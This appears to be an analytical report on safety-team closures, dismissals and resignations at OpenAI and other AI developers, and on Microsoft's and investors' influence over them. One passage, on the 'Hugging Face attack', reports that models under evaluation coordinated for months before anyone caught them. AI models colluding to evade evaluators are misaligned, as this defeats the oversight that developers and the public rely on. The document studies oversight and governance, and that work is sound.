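The accounts are partly compatible. By the researchers' own account, OpenAI was writing some of its rules during the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak could have followed the usual practice and still crossed a line that managers thought was clear. Achiam, who left OpenAI in July, argued that the type of information was critical to judging such a drastic step, and that the company had disclosed too little. He did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Achiam seems right. A company may have legal reasons to say little about people it has fired, but its silence leaves outsiders unable to tell whether it fired them for misconduct or in retaliation.

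Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, said that California generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government, to law enforcement or to someone inside their company, but not those who go to private outsiders. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the three would probably not qualify for this protection. Bullock withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had treated them fairly.

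Even if OpenAI was justified, the dismissals could discourage other staff from sharing information with outside testers. Employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't easily tell how much they may share.

Two days after the first reports, a more senior employee, David Robinson, announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned because OpenAI's "culture is broken". Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany the company's major launches. He argued that its method of releasing products and repairing faults as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as models become more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that Robinson wants AI developers to operate more like nuclear plants. OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety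 Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the dismissals. Some readers online wanted employees who resign on principle to disclose how many shares they hold, which is a fair question about motives but doesn't answer Robinson's argument.

### Which kinds of cut were these?

| Date | Event | Kind of cut | Known effect on staff |
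|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Aschenbrenner and Izmailov | Dismissal of individuals | Two left |
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Resignations, alleged shortage of computing power, dissolved team | Two leaders left, others moved |
| To August 2024 | AGI safety staff | Mostly resignations | About 30 to 16, by Kokotajlo's estimate |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Resignation, dissolved team | Leader left, others moved |
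| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | Dissolved team | Six or seven moved |
| February 2026 | Safety executive | Dismissal of an individual | One left |
| July 2026 | Merger with research | Changed reporting line, departure of the head | One left |
| July 2026 | Preparedness | Work divided among teams; OpenAI denies dissolving the team | No known job losses |
| October 2026 | Wang, Korbak and Balesni | Dismissal of individuals | Three left |
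| October 2026 | Robinson | Resignation | One left |

OpenAI has repeatedly moved a safety team's members to other groups after the team's leader left or changed jobs. It did this with Superalignment and AGI Readiness, and in a milder form with Preparedness. None of these events was a layoff, so they do not support the idea that OpenAI cuts safety staff to save wages. A team that disappears with its leader probably depended heavily on that person's standing with senior managers. Some leaders may also have resigned because they knew a reorganisation was coming, in which case the planned closure led to the resignation.

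Five of the six people OpenAI dismissed were accused of mishandling or leaking information. Safety researchers are more exposed to such accusations than most engineers, because part of their work is to discuss a company's weaknesses with outside experts. A strict secrecy policy would therefore affect them more even if managers applied it evenly. For this reason, these dismissals are weak evidence of deliberate retaliation, but they suggest that tighter secrecy can reduce a safety team's independence.

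### The evidence of new hiring

Reports of safety-team closures leave out the people who joined. Kolter's figure of about 200 people covers safety work at OpenAI in general. Kokotajlo's estimate of 16 is much lower partly because it includes only people working mainly on the dangers of AGI. No public data track the number over time using a single definition.

Several other facts suggest continued investment. OpenAI recruited Scandinaro from a direct competitor, which would be odd if managers intended to abandon his team, although he headed it for only about five months. The company began searching for a permanent successor to Heidecke and, according to Stan, started a Safety Fellowship, though temporary fellowships don't replace permanent posts. The planned contracts with outside assessors would add people OpenAI does not directly employ.

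OpenAI also continues to publish safety work. Its *Safety* news page lists an October 2026 report on community safety with new protections for teenagers, and a November 2026 tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. These publications show that safety work continues, but they don't indicate how many people do it.

OpenAI may well employ more safety staff than it did in 2023 but have fewer, or less senior, people working on long-term dangers. That would be a shift towards the safeguards that paying customers notice, but the available figures are not enough to confirm it. The team closures can't be used to measure OpenAI's total safety effort, because the figures show that most members of the closed teams moved to other jobs in the company.

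### Is safety work better inside the product and research teams?

Brockman defended the 2026 changes by saying that more capable models needed "more robust" safeguards and "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". This is a good practical argument, because a tester who works alongside the people training a model can report a dangerous ability early enough for them to change the training, while a separate team may see the model only when it is nearly finished and close to launch. The Next Web adds that a central team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on.

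Superalignment partly supports this view. It was a separate team with a famous leader and a public promise of resources, but Leike still complained that it could not get enough chips. Making a team separate does little to protect it if someone else controls the resources it needs.

The argument for a separate safety team is that when safety conflicts with a launch date, the disagreement reaches someone senior enough to stop the launch. Fortune reported that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side before she left in 2024. If one manager is responsible for both research progress and safety, that manager can settle the matter lower down, and the board may never hear of it. Glaese's job combines the two responsibilities. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, a manager in such a job will tend to favor the work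 with more visible results.

In early August 2026, within weeks of splitting up its Preparedness team, OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold that the company itself called critical. So OpenAI could still show restraint without one team in charge of the assessment. But this is an imperfect test of these claims, because OpenAI did not say who made the decision, and the people and procedures were largely the same as before the split. If the split weakened the system, the effects might take a year or more to appear.

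The Hugging Face attack is evidence on the other side, because it happened while the Preparedness team existed. The Next Web reported that models under evaluation had coordinated for months before anyone caught them, so having a separate team evidently did not guarantee that OpenAI would notice. But this is weaker evidence against having a separate team than it may seem, because the spokesperson's 2025 statement suggests that several teams were already sharing the work.

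The two arguments also apply to different jobs. People who change how a model trains, or who build its safeguards, gain a lot from working beside its engineers. People who judge whether the finished model is safe enough gain less from working that closely, and they need to be able to give an unwelcome answer. OpenAI could embed the first group with the engineers and keep the second group separate. Its Safety Advisory Group is already partly separate, though not from the chief executive, who appoints it.

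None of the teams OpenAI closed could block a release, but the reorganisations may have made it harder for a team to bring an objection to the people who can. Outsiders could check this if OpenAI published how long testers had for each model, how often they advised against a launch and how often the chief executive overruled them.

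## What power did Microsoft's stake give it, and how was it used?

Along with its stake in OpenAI, Microsoft could build OpenAI's models into its own products, and for several years it was OpenAI's only supplier of computing power. This gave it a lot of influence over OpenAI's business, but none of its known rights let it hire, dismiss or move OpenAI's staff. The clearest evidence that a rush to release OpenAI's models led managers to break up a safety team comes from inside Microsoft.

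### What the money bought

The most detailed public account of the deal is *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority on whether Microsoft had taken control of OpenAI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, about $2 billion in March 2021 (inferred from the published total), $10 billion in January 2023 and an undisclosed sum in October 2024.

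Until 2025, a cap limited what Microsoft could earn from its investment in OpenAI. Investors could receive up to a certain multiple of their money, and anything above that went to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Under a hypothetical cap of 20 times, an investor who put in $1 billion could get back at most $20 billion.

Microsoft and OpenAI have since rewritten the deal twice. OpenAI (2025) announced the first new terms alongside its restructuring that October, and OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment the following April. In the table below, Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service.

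| | 2023 agreements | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Capped returns | About 27% of the company, worth about $135 billion | Still a major shareholder |
| Revenue share | Each company pays the other | Continues until experts verify that OpenAI has built AGI | Only OpenAI pays, until 2030 and up to a total cap |
| Computing power | Microsoft is the exclusive supplier | Microsoft loses its right of first refusal; OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company, but they launch first on Azure |
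| Rights to the models | Exclusive licence that leaves out AGI | Licence until 2032 that includes AGI | Licence until 2032, no longer exclusive |

The restructuring removed the cap on returns, and Microsoft's stake was by then worth about ten times what it had invested. An owner with uncapped shares gains more from fast growth but also loses more if an accident ruins the company, so the change could have made Microsoft either more or less patient about safety testing.

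### Which rights could affect safety staff?

A board seat would have been Microsoft's most direct way to influence staffing decisions, because directors choose the chief executive. Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements let it appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. As an investor, it could vote on little beyond the usual protections for its money. From December 2023 to July 2024, it could also send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team during those months, so an observer might have heard of the plan and commented on it if managers took it to the board.

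The revenue share and the licence gave Microsoft reasons to want new models quickly, but no say over who worked at OpenAI. According to the Competition and Markets Authority, OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. The licence affected Microsoft's own staff more directly, because they had to turn each model into products.

Microsoft could most plausibly have affected safety research indirectly, through its supply of computing power. The regulator found that Microsoft could use its control of supply to exert "a high degree of influence" over OpenAI, whose demand for chips was growing rapidly. When chips are scarce, managers have to ration them, and long-term safety research is easy to cut. Microsoft was still the exclusive supplier when Jan Leike complained of a shortage in May 2024, so limits on its supply may have contributed to the shortage. But OpenAI decided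 how to divide the chips it received, and nobody has shown that Microsoft influenced how many went to safety research.

OpenAI told the regulator that it alone decided how to divide resources between research and training, safety work and commercial products. This is direct evidence, but it comes from an interested party, because OpenAI was arguing at the time that Microsoft had no material influence over it. Microsoft itself accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, and OpenAI later gave the regulator examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage.

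The regulator concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. In British merger law, a company has material influence if it can affect another company's policy, and control if it can determine that policy. The evidence of influence included a collaboration that OpenAI proposed in early 2023 with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. OpenAI discussed the idea with Microsoft, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The evidence against control was that OpenAI made a deal with Apple, found new investors and launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's customers.

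The published decision does not mention Microsoft interfering with safety staff. This is only mildly reassuring, because the regulator was investigating competition and removed many commercially sensitive passages before publication.

### The five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as a director. It said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". By the evening of 21 November, OpenAI had announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would change. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the three directors from outside the company, resigned, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

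Later testimony suggests why a chief executive's candour can matter for safety. In May 2026 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had once wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When asked, she said she did not think he had been telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Her testimony does not establish that this incident led to Altman's dismissal. She gave it in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure, which a jury rejected the same month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

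Microsoft had no part in Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's board did not consult it and told it less than an hour before the public announcement. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new AI laboratory, and on 21 November it confirmed that it would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join. During the crisis it had very little direct contact with the board and dealt mainly with Altman and other senior staff. Altman also relayed proposals for the new board to Microsoft, but its views on them were not decisive.

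Employees applied the most visible pressure. A large majority signed a petition, organised by staff and executives, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Their motives were probably mixed, since some owned shares in OpenAI, as Daniel Kokotajlo did, and would have lost a lot of money if the company collapsed.

Much less is known about the other investors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of former staff and lawyers critical of the restructuring, cites a Reuters report from 20 November that investors were considering suing the board. The prospect of a lawsuit could have worried the directors, but the report is not evidence that it changed their minds.

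The Competition and Markets Authority called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events, although it thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. That seems fair, because Microsoft got its way by offering people jobs, which any rich competitor could have done without owning part of OpenAI. But its investment probably made the offer more attractive, because Microsoft already had a licence to most of OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers to run it.

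The crisis is the best-documented case of Microsoft affecting who ran OpenAI. Microsoft supported Altman, who as chief executive decides on releases and appoints the staff group that advises on them, so its support could have had a lasting effect on safety. A different chief executive might have kept the Superalignment team, which OpenAI closed six months after the crisis, but there is no evidence that Microsoft backed Altman to weaken safety work.

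### What the attorneys general required

The crisis also set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Its first plan, in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit as a charity with no control over the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for changes, and OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a public benefit corporation.

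Microsoft had a strong position in these negotiations. OpenAI complained to the British regulator that Microsoft had an incentive to use the proposed restructuring to increase its influence. Microsoft eventually supported the change, and Fortune reports that the new agreement lifted a restriction on raising capital that dated from the companies' 2019 partnership.

Both states accepted the restructuring on conditions. As well as the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the company's directors, these include the rule that directors consider only OpenAI's mission on safety questions, and the safety committee's power to halt a release. The agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) explains how some of this should work:

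- A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive.
- The nonprofit can use the company's staff, research and models free of charge when it reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
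- The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. It must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own right to appoint directors.
- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

California's agreement is more than a voluntary commitment, because OpenAI signed it and consented to a San Francisco court resolving disputes. But neither the agreement nor the conditions that the Delaware Department of Justice announced set a minimum number of safety staff or a safety budget. OpenAI must warn California before weakening the safety committee, but no clause specifically requires it to do so before closing a safety team.

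It is unclear whether the committee could veto such a closure. Its approval right covers "actions relating to safety and security", which might include splitting up the people who test for catastrophic risks. But the right must also match the committee's earlier practice, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published the 2024 document setting out the committee's powers. The mission-only rule is narrower still, since it applies to directors. OpenAI's chief research officer announced the merger of the safety teams into research in July 2026, and managers can make many such changes without a board vote.

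The nonprofit's right to use company staff could be one of the most useful conditions in the California agreement. Part-time directors cannot check the safety work of a company with thousands of employees by themselves. Not For Private Gain calls for the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts, and the nonprofit could ask the company to supply some of them.

### Who controls OpenAI's board?

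The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, but when the restructuring took effect, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Both states required the nonprofit to have at least one more director who wasn't on the company's board within a year. Even then, most of the people overseeing the company would also be on its board, with different legal duties in each role. California addressed this with annual training on those duties.

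Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever made the business follow its values. He leaves out the nonprofit board's attempt to use its power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive. That attempt failed within days, which supports the broader worry that formal control may not survive a revolt by employees and a major partner.

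Not For Private Gain explains that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but if the nonprofit disagrees, they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. In October 2025 Microsoft held about 27% of the company and the nonprofit 26%, which left 47% for everyone else. If votes matched those stakes, the other shareholders could not have removed a director against the nonprofit's wishes without Microsoft's support, and Microsoft would have needed about 85% of the other shareholders' votes to do so.

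This may be the strongest formal power Microsoft gained over the board, but it is poorly suited to changing a safety team. The nonprofit would choose the replacement director, and a public fight over the board would take a lot of effort to influence a staffing decision. The shareholders' power would matter more if directors became cautious about safety simply because they feared a vote.

The nonprofit has a financial interest too, because it will receive extra shares if the value of the company's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the safety committee to favour speed. The concern is reasonable, because California's rule requires committee members to ignore money when they decide on safety but doesn't remove the incentive.

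### From Microsoft to the stock market

By the time of the April 2026 amendment, Microsoft had lost much of its hold over OpenAI. OpenAI can now buy computing power from Microsoft's competitors and sell its products through them. Investors have put more than $180 billion into the company (Garfinkle 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Microsoft's first three investments total $13 billion, about 7% of that.

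Microsoft has also come to depend on OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox. Microsoft would find it costly to quarrel with such a large customer, and it would have reason to want OpenAI to keep growing even if it sold all its shares.

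OpenAI now has to persuade mostly new investors. In June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. OpenAI said it had not chosen a date because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

Since then, people have given different reasons for the delay. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported in late June that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. In September Altman ruled out an IPO in 2026 and said that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so.

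The company's fundraising makes that last statement harder to accept. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reported on 1 December that OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected. A company struggling to meet its fundraising targets has commercial reasons to delay a share sale, even if Altman sincerely thinks safety should come first. The delay is therefore weak evidence that safety concerns can override investors' wishes.

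If OpenAI sold shares to the public, the new shareholders could not appoint directors while the nonprofit keeps that power. But OpenAI would have a share price that moves every day, and managers might worry that delaying a model would lower it. Whether that pressure led to safety-team cuts would depend on how much the directors and the safety committee shielded managers from it.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

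Microsoft had its own safety team, called ethics and society, which at its largest, in 2020, had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. The team helped product designers apply the company's general principles on AI, partly through a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how a product might cause harm. Later it studied the risks of adding OpenAI's technology to Microsoft's products.

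In October 2022 a reorganisation reduced the team to about seven people. Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, explained the change, and reported it in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Montgomery said there was "very very high" pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". He said most of the team would therefore move to other parts of the company.

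An employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying the team was concerned about Microsoft's negative effects on society. He refused because "the pressures remain the same". He also said the team was evolving, not disappearing, and that product groups would take over more of its work. On 6 March 2023, about five months later, he told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

The October change is unusually good evidence that commercial pressure led to a safety-team cut, because a senior manager told the affected staff the reason as it happened. Most of them kept jobs at Microsoft, so the change mainly dispersed the team. The March change was a layoff, part of 10,000 job losses across Microsoft, and its cause is less clear. The October recording cannot show whether the same pressure or a general need to save money caused the layoff.

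Neither ChatGPT's release in November 2022 nor Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023 can explain the pressure, because the October meeting took place before both. Microsoft already had the right to use OpenAI's models, and it saw a chance to overtake its competitors. A few months later it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year in revenue. On that estimate, a month's delay in gaining one point would cost Microsoft about $167 million in revenue.

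Before Microsoft launched Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures using an OpenAI model, the team warned that the tool could produce images that were hard to tell from living artists' work. The team suggested blocking requests that used living artists' names and creating a marketplace to sell artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in test countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the team's concerns. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft made other changes, but they suggest that even before the cut, the team could advise on a launch but not impose conditions on it.

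Microsoft denied that it was reducing its safety effort. It said that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams who worked on its AI principles, and had expanded its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules and reviews sensitive uses. It gave no headcounts at the time, and did not say how much of their time these people spent on safety, so the size of the increase was unclear. Its claim is plausible, though, so the loss of one team doesn't show that the company as a whole was doing less on safety.

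Growth elsewhere might not replace the central team's work. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Meyer (2023, *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*) that Microsoft had built ethical principles into its whole organisation, but that this was "probably not long-term stable" without a central team.

The recording documents pressure from Microsoft's leaders on Microsoft's own staff. Montgomery did not describe an order to OpenAI, and neither the published agreements nor the British regulator's decision records one about safety staff. It is reasonable to infer that executives in such a hurry to sell OpenAI's models also wanted OpenAI to deliver them quickly. Concluding that OpenAI's managers gave in, and that they weakened safety teams as a result, requires two further inferences.

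The timing of OpenAI's reorganisations is some evidence against Microsoft being their main cause. OpenAI merged its safety teams into research and split up its Preparedness work in July 2026, three months after the amendment had reduced Microsoft's leverage. If that leverage had been driving the reorganisations, they should have become less common as it weakened. But by then OpenAI was relying on other investors for most of its money, so the timing does not rule out outside investment in general as a cause.

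## Does outside investment predict safety-team cuts across developers?

Outside investment is a poor predictor of safety-team cuts. Google and Meta lost safety-team leaders or broke up safety teams while paying for AI out of their own profits, and Anthropic built up its safety staff while raising billions from investors. No well-known study estimates how investment affects safety staffing, so the only evidence is a few cases and rough headcounts.

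| Company | Who owns it | Main funding events | Known changes in safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nonprofit parent and outside shareholders | Microsoft's investments from 2019; large rounds in October 2024 and February 2026; filing for a share sale in June 2026 | Closed or split several teams from 2024 to 2026, but also hired |
| Microsoft | Public shareholders | Pays for AI from its own revenue | Reduced its ethics and society team to about seven people in 2022 and closed it in 2023 |
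| Anthropic | Founders, staff and outside investors | More than $7 billion by late 2023; $30 billion in February 2026 | Growth since 2021; some prominent resignations |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Public shareholders; Google has owned DeepMind since 2014 | Pay for AI from Google's profits | Ethical AI team lost both leaders in 2020–21; DeepMind's safety teams grew in 2023–24 |
| Meta | Public shareholders, with the founder holding most votes | Pays for AI mainly from its own profits | Broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023; has since formed new safety teams |
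| Twitter (now X) | Public shareholders until October 2022, then Elon Musk and co-investors | $44 billion purchase, partly with loans | Cut safety engineers from 279 to 55 |
| xAI | Musk and outside investors; part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Billions of dollars a year since 2024 | Four safety staff in mid-2025; no known cut |

The comparison includes Twitter, a social network that did not build advanced AI models when Musk bought it, because a regulator obtained its safety headcounts from before and after the purchase.

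### Cuts at companies that paid their own way

Google's ethical AI team studied bias and other harms from the company's technology. Timnit Gebru, who led it with Margaret Mitchell, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the type of AI behind today's chatbots. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions for staying, and Google ended her employment at once, saying it had accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work.

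Two months later Google fired Mitchell, who had been searching her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. OpenAI later similarly accused several of its safety researchers of mishandling information.

A need for investors' money cannot explain these events, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, had more than $130 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2020. Commercial pressure may still have played a part, since the paper criticised a technology that Google already used in its search engine. The team mainly lost independence rather than staff, as Google said in May 2021 that it would double its responsible AI research staff to about 200.

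Meta set up its Responsible AI team in 2019 and broke it up in November 2023. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others went to the team that runs Meta's AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to work on safety. Layoffs had shrunk the team earlier that year, while Meta was cutting about 21,000 jobs across the company.

Meta was not short of money either, with a profit of $39 billion in 2023. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes, so other shareholders could not have forced the cuts on him. But Meta's share price had fallen by more than 60% in 2022, and shareholders wanted lower costs. Existing investors can therefore put pressure on a company in a year when it raises nothing from new ones.

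In October 2025, Meta cut jobs among the staff who review its products for privacy and other risks, saying that automated checks could do more of the work. It has also formed new teams. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a panel of experts graded nine companies, Meta listed one team for preparedness, alignment and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and another for AI security. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the index, but it did not say how many people were on these teams.

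### Twitter's new owner and its debts

Musk's purchase of Twitter is a clearer case of finance adding to the pressure for cuts. The $44 billion deal, completed in October 2022, left the company with about $13 billion of debt. Interest on that debt came to more than $1 billion a year, compared with revenue of about $5 billion in 2021.

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to make the company, by then called X Corp., answer questions about its safety work. The regulator's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* found that trust and safety staff worldwide had fallen by a third since the takeover. Moderators employed directly by X had fallen by more than half, and public policy staff by almost 80%. The steepest fall was among safety engineers, from 279 at the takeover to 55 the following May, according to the Australian Computer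 Society.

Twitter lost 80% of its safety engineers, but its whole workforce shrank at about the same rate, so these figures don't show that it singled out safety work. Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that total staff had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, or roughly 81%. Trust and safety as a whole shrank by less, presumably because the total included moderators who worked for outside contractors.

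The loans could therefore explain why Twitter cut so many jobs, but they are not evidence that it cut safety more deeply than other work. Musk's opinions probably mattered too. He had promised looser moderation, and X reinstated more than 6,100 banned accounts in Australia, which did not reduce its wage bill. It had originally suspended just under 200 of them for hateful conduct.

Twitter is also a poor guide to what happens after an ordinary funding round. Musk bought the whole company and made himself chief executive, while the investors in OpenAI and Anthropic bought minority stakes and left the existing managers in charge.

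### When the money came with growth

Large investments have often led to rapid hiring. In 2023 The Information reported that Anthropic, which had raised more than $7 billion in total, had grown that year from 85 employees to 300. OpenAI had raised $11 billion and had grown from 375 employees in February to 770. These totals include salespeople and engineers, so safety staff could have become a smaller share of each company. But the number of safety staff at Anthropic must have risen since the company was founded in 2021. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that it had 40 technical safety researchers.

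Anthropic has also lost prominent staff. Mrinank Sharma, who had led its safeguards research team since it began, worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on models' tendency to flatter users. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) recounts that Sharma resigned in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Anthropic announced its $30 billion funding round the same week.

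Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September over fears that AI could cause human extinction. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* reports that Shaya Zarkesh, who had already left, wrote to former colleagues in December that Anthropic's safety standards might have little effect on other developers unless the companies trusted each other more. Neither Coxon's complaint about the danger of the technology nor Zarkesh's about strategy is evidence that Anthropic had cut a safety team.

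Google DeepMind has no outside investors, and its safety teams grew. Its researchers reported in 2024 that the teams working on AGI alignment and frontier safety had grown by 39% in the previous year and by another 37% so far that year, nearly doubling in total.

xAI shows a weakness in using cuts as the measure, because it never had much of a safety team to cut. In answers published in the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the company reported three AI safety engineers and one person working on product safety. At about the same time, xAI raised $10 billion in shares and loans. A year later the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

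A list of safety-team cuts would omit xAI but include a company that had moved six people out of a safety staff of 200. Intelligibberish recommends judging developers by how long their safety teams last, but that measure has the same fault, because a company can avoid a bad score by never naming a team.

### How many people work on safety?

The best public headcounts of safety teams differ too much to show reliably whether a team has grown or shrunk. The table compares two outside estimates with figures from people inside the companies.

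| Developer | McAleese, 2025 | Olson, 2026 | Figures from insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | About 200 | 16 on AGI safety (Kokotajlo, 2024); about 200 on all safety work (Kolter) |
| Anthropic | 40 | Included in the total | None |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | Included in the total | 30 to 50 on AGI alignment and frontier safety (2024) |
| Meta | 5 | Not included | None |
| xAI | Not included | Two or three | Four (2025) |

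McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. He tried to include only people working full-time on technical safety research, which leaves out most people who build filters or enforce usage policies. He separately counted ten people working on governance at OpenAI and ten at Google DeepMind.

McAleese's figures may well be too low. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noted that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen between his 2022 and 2025 surveys, and suggested that he might be undercounting the field by 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that part of the increase came from a change in method. The new version assumes that each organisation has had its current number of staff since it was founded. This is reasonable for a rough picture of the whole field, but it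 means that his yearly series cannot show a cut at any one developer.

The other estimate is Bloomberg columnist Olson's (2026) rough count of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her total as about 373 out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%, and criticises the count for leaving "safety" undefined.

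For the same companies except xAI, McAleese's research figures add up to 85, less than a quarter of Olson's total. Nearly two-thirds of the gap comes from OpenAI. Olson's figure of 200 for OpenAI matches Zico Kolter's for all safety work, and McAleese's 15 is close to Daniel Kokotajlo's for AGI safety alone, so both could be roughly right. If OpenAI lost all 15 researchers McAleese counts and hired 15 people to build content filters, Olson's total would not change.

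Surveying the companies has produced little data on safety staffing. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked each developer how many technical staff worked primarily on safety research. Of the five companies that returned the survey, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. OpenAI instead named its teams and their leaders, and its reorganisation in July 2026 made that list out of date within weeks.

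Z.ai reported 20 to 30 safety staff in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and "10+" in July 2026, but it may not have lost anyone, because the two answers didn't cover the same teams. The first covered three teams, including one for evaluation and one for post-training, the last stage of a model's training. The second covered a single "Safety Center" that worked on product safety. Z.ai sold shares to the public in Hong Kong between the two surveys, but these figures don't show that the sale led to safety cuts.

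### Why timing proves little

Critics often point out that a developer closed a safety team shortly before or after raising money. When a company raises money often, the two events are likely to fall close together even if they are unrelated.

If large funding events happened at random, twice a year on average, the six-month window centered on any given date would contain one event on average. The chance that it would contain none is e⁻¹, or 37%, so a random date would have a 63% chance of falling within three months of a funding event. The chance that four independent dates would all do so is 0.63⁴, or 16%. If the events came exactly six months apart, every date would fall within three months of one.

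This makes OpenAI's record look less suspicious. The company closed or split up four teams, the last three within three months of a large funding round or of its filing for a share sale. It closed the first, Superalignment, more than four months before the next large round, not counting sales of employees' own shares. If the dates were random, at least three of the four would fall within three months of a large round or the filing 53% of the time.

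A stricter rule would make a match more informative. If only funding in the three months before a cut counts, the chance of a match falls to 39% for one date and 2.4% for four. But investors negotiate for months before a company announces a deal, so managers could feel the pressure before the announcement. Researchers would also have to fix the rule and the list of cuts before comparing dates, because it is easy to find a window that fits.

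The dates are also not independent. A fast-growing company raises money and reorganises more often, so matches would be more common than the calculation suggests, even if investment did not cause the reorganisations.

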